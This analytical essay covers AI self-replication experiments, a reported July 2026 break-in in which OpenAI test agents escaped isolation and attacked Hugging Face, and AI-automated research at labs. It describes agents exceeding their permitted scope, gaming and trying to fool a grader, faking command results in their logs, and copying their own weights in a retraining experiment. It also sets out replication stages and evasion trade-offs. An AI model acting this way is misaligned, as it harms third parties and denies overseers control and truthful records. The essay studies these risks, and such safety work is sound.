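The clearest early example comes from a 2020 experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, which Grey and Segerie describe. The agents earned points only for hiding or for finding each other. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks, build barriers and lock them in place, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barriers. Controlling objects was an instrumental goal, which the agents acquired by practising in an environment where it helped them win. The experiment therefore can't show that a system would bring such habits to an unfamiliar task.

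A later case looks more like the resource-gathering Omohundro had in mind. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, also trying to take something nobody had authorised them to take.

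Researchers have also tried to provoke models into copying themselves. Air and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Greenblatt's team trained the model on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This behaviour depended heavily on a situation the researchers had constructed, which is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about cases where someone really does plan to retrain a model against its existing values.

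Other tests use a more ordinary trigger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent must spread work evenly across servers while an automated process periodically shuts some of its services down. In a 2025 study with a comparable set-up, over half of the language models tried to replicate themselves. This fits the theory well, since survival helps an agent do its job. But it is also hard to interpret, because engineers normally start extra copies of a program to keep a service running. The worrying cases are those in which an agent starts extra copies after someone has told it to stay within a quota.

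The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a less alarming result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate. The evidence so far is that some models gather resources or copy themselves in particular situations. It doesn't establish the lasting drive across situations that the strongest forms of the power-seeking argument need.

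### What self-replication requires

A system with such a drive could act on it only if it could support itself. To replicate, it would need money or a way to do without it, rented or stolen computing power, and its own parameters, often called weights, to run on the new machine. It would also need to stay in operation by restarting after faults and avoiding removal. In 2024 METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measurements, used the term "rogue replication threat" for a population of copies that could do all this without human help.

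METR ran early tests of these skills in 2023, on agents built from GPT-4 and Claude. According to Grey and Segerie, the agents could navigate websites that sell computing power and set up basic servers to run a model. In a well-known exchange, GPT-4 persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. The agents failed at long sequences of steps, struggled to recover from errors, and could not reliably set up working copies of themselves. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but people still often quote the CAPTCHA story as though it described a complete escape.

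AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining computing power and money, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it there. The tasks are simplified, and typical ones include passing a financial service's identity checks or buying time from a cloud provider. When AISI published the benchmark in 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Air and colleagues report that it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, under a generous rule that required only one success in ten attempts.

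AISI has since tracked 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

A system that scores 60% on the separate parts of replication may be much less likely to complete the whole process. If it had to pass four stages in a row, each with an independent 60% chance, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A real attempt is harder still, because the system must remain undetected throughout and a real bank checks identities more carefully than a test environment does. AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely at the time. However, a real system could retry after a failure.

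AISI defines self-replication as copying that nobody has explicitly prompted, yet in RepliBench the tester assigns the task. The benchmark therefore measures whether a system could copy itself if it tried. Nearly all the results from 2026 have the same limitation.

### Breaking in and copying, end to end

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, combined the stages in May 2026. They gave each agent a single instruction to take control of a deliberately vulnerable server on an isolated network and install a working AI model there. No human helped after that. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

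| Model | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The first column helps to explain the rise from 6% to 81%, which drew most of the attention. All the Claude models could already break into this easy target, so almost all of the improvement was in getting the copy to run, where AISI had found models weak a year earlier. The table is therefore good evidence that running the copy is less of an obstacle than it was, though it provides little evidence about progress in hacking.

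The highest score also doesn't measure self-replication in the strict sense. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. This matters for loss of control because developers guard the weights of the models that are best at replicating, while the open-weight models are less good at it. AISI cites estimates that open models trail by four to eight months. If that lag holds here, open-weight models would have matched Opus 4.6's skill some time between June and October 2026. A guarded model could also spread an open-weight one and give it the same instructions, which might work just as well for a system whose only goal is to complete its task.

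The team then tested whether copies could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness at each step. This run shows that a chain of copies is possible. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets also differed.

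Refusals offered some protection. GPT-5.4 declined in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate drops to about 15% if refusals count as failures. Opus 4.6 declined in only four of 40. Air and colleagues warn that rewording the request avoided many of the Qwen models' refusals, and that anyone with a model's weights can train the refusals away.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the task easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, the instruction named the target, and the passwords the agent needed were stored where it could find them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself to a new server, but added that ordinary malware has copied itself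 for decades.

### Replication on cheap devices

Palisade's copies needed servers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, and few vulnerable machines have them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a replicator could manage without powerful GPUs. Their study covers household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, which are numerous and usually badly protected.

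The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes three experiments. In the first, a small model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. In the second, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. In the third, they tested whether models could carry out the whole copying cycle on a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete it, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials.

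Zhou and Freeman conclude from this that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because no experiment had one model that was both small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to spread between them. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too big for the devices it was copying to. The imitation devices also had an entrance that required no login. The researchers extrapolate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, an estimate they describe as rough.

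Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. He is right that nobody has yet demonstrated a self-sufficient replicator of this kind. But Zhou and Freeman disclosed the same limits, and testing the parts separately is a reasonable way to study something that nobody should build whole. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, also has a commercial interest in its warning about the open-weight models that compete with them. That is a reason to repeat the experiments independently, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong.

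### How far a population of copies could grow

A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Palisade built a public simulator that applies its measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that, at Opus 4.6's success rate, the simulator produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. Real targets are limited, and another twelve hours at the same rate would require about 170 million vulnerable servers with powerful GPUs.

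Failed attempts would do little to stop growth. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that needed an hour per attempt and succeeded one time in three could make about 80 more copies in ten days, if it had 80 suitable machines to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough GPU power, and they did not test whether an agent could do this.

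Detection might also come much sooner than the median suggests. The larger Qwen model occupies about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly compared moving 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Smaller models are easier to hide, but TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that a replicator on household devices would still have to trade speed against stealth, because transfers of several gigabytes to a television box are conspicuous. Air and colleagues counter that companies working with AI move large models all the time, so a transfer might not stand out there.

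Household devices would ease the shortage of targets. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describes Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices that came to light in 2025. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could run 120,000 copies of the model in Anthropic's experiment, if every device were as powerful as the television boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would need about seven weeks to become 120,000, which would give defenders much longer to react than in Palisade's simulator. Each copy would also be slow, producing one token every two and a half seconds, or about 34,000 a day. An agent at that speed would take hours to do work that the same model does in minutes in a data centre.

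A population of replicators that earned the money to rent its GPUs would face a different limit. Renting one GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month for each copy. TechRadar reports the suggestion that a replicator might sell its services on a freelancing site. But anybody can download the same model and rent the same GPU, so competition would push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it, leaving little to pay for new copies. Crime would be more profitable, as would using someone else's hardware. A replicator could also steal login details and run on a commercial AI provider's models at the victim's expense, but then it would depend on accounts that the provider can close.

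In security, too, models small enough to run on stolen devices would face competition, because defenders can run the best available models in data centres. That advantage helps only where someone uses it, and owners of off-brand television boxes, for example, may never install an update.

Grey and Segerie argue that evolution would help the copies overcome these limits, because copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently would displace the others, leaving a population suited to survival. This requires copies that differ from one another and pass on their differences. Palisade's agents transferred their weights unchanged, so selection could act on little besides the software and instructions around the model. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested small models that reproduce with variation and found that they evolve and can adapt to narrow niches. But selection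 also lowered their mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own rate to zero, which may stop its evolution. Hintze judges that reproduction by teaching an offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for large models.

In the near future, deliberate release is more likely than escape. Air and colleagues note that criminals and state-aligned groups already use self-spreading malware and have reasons to want a version that adapts to each new target. Such a release could do great damage, but it would be a poor way to centralise power. Someone who wants lasting control needs systems that obey, and if nobody can switch the copies off, whoever released them can't control them either. To gain power themselves, the copies would have to control resources that people depend on, which is harder than surviving on neglected hardware. No replication test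 so far has measured whether they can do this.

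## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to attack it, whereas in the replication tests researchers chose a machine and told the model to break into it. Most of the public evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and what they wrote to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, and they spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

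### The test and the missed warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to reach a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which proves that it got in. Agents were told that reaching the flag any other way would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

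Many of the tasks have no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30% to 40% of tasks the named flaw doesn't lead to the flag, and OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves, 93% came from those 198. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task can pass only by cheating, and the agents that OpenAI allowed to work longest were the most likely to join the others.

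OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. There were too many for people to follow, so supervision depended on barriers around the agents and on automatic alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI gives the details. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, which the on-call responders advised could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI found that someone or something in the test had taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the fault and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents did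 not yet know about the agents' message board. More alerts would probably have made little difference, since people received the important ones and let the work continue.

### From the first message to the disclosure

On 8 July, the agents got out of the isolation that should have kept them apart from one another and from the internet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The agents set up the message board that they would use for the attack |
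| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents begin to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents suddenly stop running, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents taking over part of its own research systems |
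| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

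Hugging Face ended the break-in without help from OpenAI. When it went public, it could say only that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The defenders were also lucky. Many agents stopped at about the same moment on 12 July, which left the attack without its coordinators a day before anyone shut it out. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the agents stopped, but they think some outside process probably killed them.

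### What the agents wanted

OpenAI writes that the agents broke in to look for solutions to their tasks, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also describes a search for the answer key. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would go through their records and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and they hoped that data held at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

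Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or in the records of earlier attempts. It classified scoring as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, but their account is still the more convincing one. Both accounts hold that the agents wanted a pass mark, but an answer key would have been little use to the many agents that were already confident their task was impossible.

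Agents also tampered with the record of their own actions because they were worried about the grader. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain command results that an agent had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials. Still, loosely supervised systems rely on a person being able to read the activity log afterwards, and the fakes weaken that safeguard. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

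### What they gained and what they left alone

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained administrator-level access to one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also collected login details for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They gained less in computing resources. They took over a rented environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and kept files in another firm's storage account. The message board also let them divide up work, which their isolation should have prevented.

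Some of this fits the power-seeking argument. The classifier tagged 66 of the 100 agents as having an interest in login details or shared infrastructure beyond any immediate use. One agent reasoned that gaining general capabilities could be useful to its "peer community". But the list of motives does not include money, influence over people or survival beyond the test. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run, which an agent with a strong drive to stay in operation would have refused to do. One coordinator approved such an experiment on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

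The agents also held back in a few cases. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of what it called huge ethical risks, but it kept exploring the machines. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and put the idea to the board. A third vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the agent that had suggested it dropped the plan. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did.

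### One agent's skills and the group's

Single agents already had much of the hacking ability. The agent that found the Hugging Face login details also discovered the first weakness in the company's systems, and another was the first to run commands there. OpenAI describes two agents that each broke out of their own test machine independently. A company that prevented all communication between such agents would still have dangerous agents.

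Coordination sped up the attack. Around 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours of that confirmation, the share passed 90%. Each discovery became available to every other agent, including those that joined later. The agent that opened the board passed its notes to a later agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised the work of hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to this later agent.

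The group could also run experiments that a lone agent could not. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grader works. But an agent near the end of its budget could arrange for a signal to reach the others on the board after it had stopped. One such experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring, though the agent that ran it gained nothing from the result.

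Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even over long runs. They acknowledge, though, that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the grader. They overwrote one another's work and acted on bad forecasts, and the false belief about the grader spread as easily as the useful discoveries. A comparison with the same agents working without a board would help settle the question, but nobody has published one.

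### Accident, outlier or warning

In the transcripts, agents wrote that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Many also spent effort on helping other agents, at some disadvantage to themselves. These findings contradict an earlier, more reassuring account in Fortune (2026), which said that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. They are compatible with a remark Fortune quoted from Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face lost control of its servers whether or not the agents had aims beyond those that training gave them. They may well have had none, which would matter for questions of blame.

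OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to training that had gone wrong in an unusual setting. In its public summary, it calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and in the technical report it describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI's own evidence makes this combination look less rare, because at least a fifth of the test may be impossible and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. The model was also rewarded during training for cheating and for probing systems outside its task, and both behaviours became more common over the training runs that OpenAI examined.

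Other companies' agents have behaved in similar ways. The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other developers' agents. These reports don't show that attacks on the scale of July's are common.

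The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* carries the headline "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." A warning shot is an event that reveals a large danger while doing limited harm, and the July incident fits that description. It was also unusually easy to interpret, because the agents wrote down their plans and made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Later models might disguise theirs. But a warning is useful only if people act on it, and OpenAI had already received several smaller ones in May, June and early July.

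Whether this was a loss of control depends on how one reads "direct, constrain or stop" in the United Nations panel's definition. It was if failing at any one of the three is enough, but not if the definition requires failure at all three. OpenAI failed to direct the agents, which ignored the limits in their instructions, and failed to constrain them, but it could stop them once it tried. It halted the ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

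Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access.

Stuart Russell's question about keeping power over AI concerns systems far stronger than these agents. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen login details, one of the remaining agents wrongly attributed the failure to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

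### Christiano's comparison with a takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, said in October that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, developed the argument in three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He describes an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, as humans are now, and even an American president could do nothing to stop them.

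Christiano and Wiblin published the lectures with a summary by Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He writes that the July incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked two main escalations: the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

The transcripts largely support the claim that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles. Agents often wrote about getting past automatic security checks, but their reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. There were exceptions, including an agent that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-looking description, which would have misled any employee who read it. Wijk and colleagues may also have missed worse cases. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. The same model had powered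 some of the attackers, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents had plans beyond the test, but the inquiry did not examine whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

Christiano expects the missing ambition to come from the same training that produced the cheating. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to pursue them, and when developers punish cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The newsletter thezvi, which summarised Christiano's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes how this could lead to a takeover. A system given a hard enough task does best by taking control of whatever grades it. If people would object, the system has a reason to hide or defend that control, and defending it could grow into a takeover. The July events support the first part of this sequence, because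 agents did try to corrupt their own grading, but they show no sign of agents defending such control against people. The newsletter also says the sequence could stop early, for example if a system collected its reward and went no further, or if people noticed in time.

Christiano's estimates are much higher than those of most earlier writers. He told his Toronto audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the chance would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In the podcast interview he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, by contrast, covered the whole period to 2070. Christiano says that such numbers are opinions and aren't based on a model or on comparable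 past events. The July incident is a reason to take the danger seriously, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Much of his estimate depends on how quickly AI will speed up AI research, and the break-in provides no evidence about that.

### Whether anyone gained power

In terms of the five-step argument, the July incident is good evidence that companies supervise agents less closely when they run large numbers of them, and that unsupervised agents can acquire dangerous capabilities, or at least use them in ways that nobody chose. It is not an example of power centralisation, because nobody gained lasting power from it. The agents lost their access to Hugging Face within days, and OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research systems. A few agents did come to organise the rest, and the most active coordinator issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was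 running, but they had authority only over other agents.

The incident bears more directly on the claim that machines could replace human helpers who might refuse. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, at least briefly. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did. Some of these agents saw no way to report what they knew, so a simple reporting channel might have changed the result. Still, it would be surprising if nobody talked in a group of 700 human hackers, most of whom knew they were doing something wrong.

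These agents would have been of little use to anyone seeking power, because they disregarded their instructions. But OpenAI expects attackers to build and refine groups of agents like these on purpose. It also reports, from preliminary experiments, that the agents' tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This is encouraging for preventing accidents, but it also suggests that an operator can make agents with these skills far more obedient without retraining them, which would make them more useful to someone seeking power.

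## AI systems doing the research at AI companies

About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. AI companies use such models internally, and one of the most valuable uses is helping to build the next model. If AI did most of this work, a company's systems could become far more capable within months. The public would see only the products the company chose to sell, and few employees would understand how the newest systems were developed. Power could then shift to that company even if no agent broke into anything.

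In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others, writing in a personal capacity, published a paper on the possibility of AI systems doing AI research. A few thousand people now develop the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of one system at once. Hinton and colleagues warn that a small lead could then become a decisive advantage for one company or state and weaken the institutions that restrain it. They add that even the prospect of such an advantage could provoke an international conflict, presumably because a rival would want to act before the other side gained it.

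If AI systems did the research, AI companies would also depend on the consent of far fewer employees. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The wider argument expects a loss of human cooperation in armies and governments, and that loss would begin at AI companies.

### How much of the research AI already does

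Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of the work under human supervision, which InfoCom describes as limited to general direction. Anthropic says in its September post on the measure that it used its own models to rate the work. A model that overrates the work of similar models would inflate the share.

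People still lead most of the Anthropic research that Claude contributes to. More than 90% of the company's research involves AI substantially, according to Inc. Russia, which describes a letter that the heads of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent to the British prime minister on 30 November. Anthropic had not recorded any case of a model being developed fully autonomously. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of the progress, because Claude could lead a hundred routine experiments while a person has the one idea that makes the next model better.

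OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this in *Research acceleration* as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. An intern can ask for help, so the announcement can be consistent with OpenAI's figure for October, when its agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

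The AISI letter also gives figures for OpenAI's use of agents. On an average day, each OpenAI researcher directs agent work equivalent to almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company. These figures measure how much AI work OpenAI uses, some of which may be useless. AISI cautions that many of its statistics are the developers' own estimates.

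Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Original research requires this ability, but also the judgment to pick a good question, which models lacked when METR had them design AI evaluations.

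### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The companies' figures are hard for outsiders to check. METR came closer to doing so than anyone else had when it examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi quotes its report, dated 5 November, at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

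The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and believes other causes played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution comes from assisting human researchers.

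Only three months earlier, Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR judged that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

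The two claims are closer than they look, because they use different comparisons. METR compares Anthropic's current pace of research with its past pace, while Anthropic compares it with the pace it would have today without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the past pace. AI would then be making the research about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than twice. These inputs are METR's rough central estimates, so the calculation shows only that the two claims are compatible. Anthropic's August statement is therefore weak evidence against rapid acceleration.

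Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was about double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them.

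Even if the twelvefold gain for individuals is accurate, it wouldn't make the company twelve times faster. Suppose a researcher spends one day writing code and then waits four days for an experiment to finish. If AI makes the coding twelve times faster, the project still takes just over four days instead of five, so her overall pace is only about 22% faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that AI progress would be only 1.75 times as fast if employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

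Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is a serious alternative to automated research as an explanation for the public trend up to April 2026. It fits METR's result less well, because reasoning models were already on sale during much of METR's baseline period. But METR suggests that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. The index consists of tasks with checkable answers, so Naam's complaint that benchmarks overstate what AI does in real work applies to it too.

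Readers of the public report have to take much of it on trust. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and might give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

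METR accepts no payment for such work, although the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. In May, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. The November result also went against what METR's team had expected, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased it. A doubled pace is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test it properly.

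### The feedback model

A company that has doubled its pace once may not be able to double it again. AI can speed up the research that improves AI, but good ideas also become harder to find. A simple model compares the two effects using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research effort so far) doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips.

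Suppose AI does all the research. To double efficiency once more, the company must multiply its cumulative research input by 2 to the power 1/*r*. Each doubling therefore takes 2 to the power 1/*r* times as much effort as the one before. But efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so the same chips now supply twice as much research effort per month. If *T*ₙ is the time that the *n*th doubling takes, then

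$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{(1-r)/r}$$

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, even though AI does all the work. Each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last if *r* is 1.25, and about 1.19 times as long if *r* is 0.8. The difference seems small at first but accumulates, as the table shows for a company whose first doubling takes four months.

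| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.5 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 19 months | 98 months |

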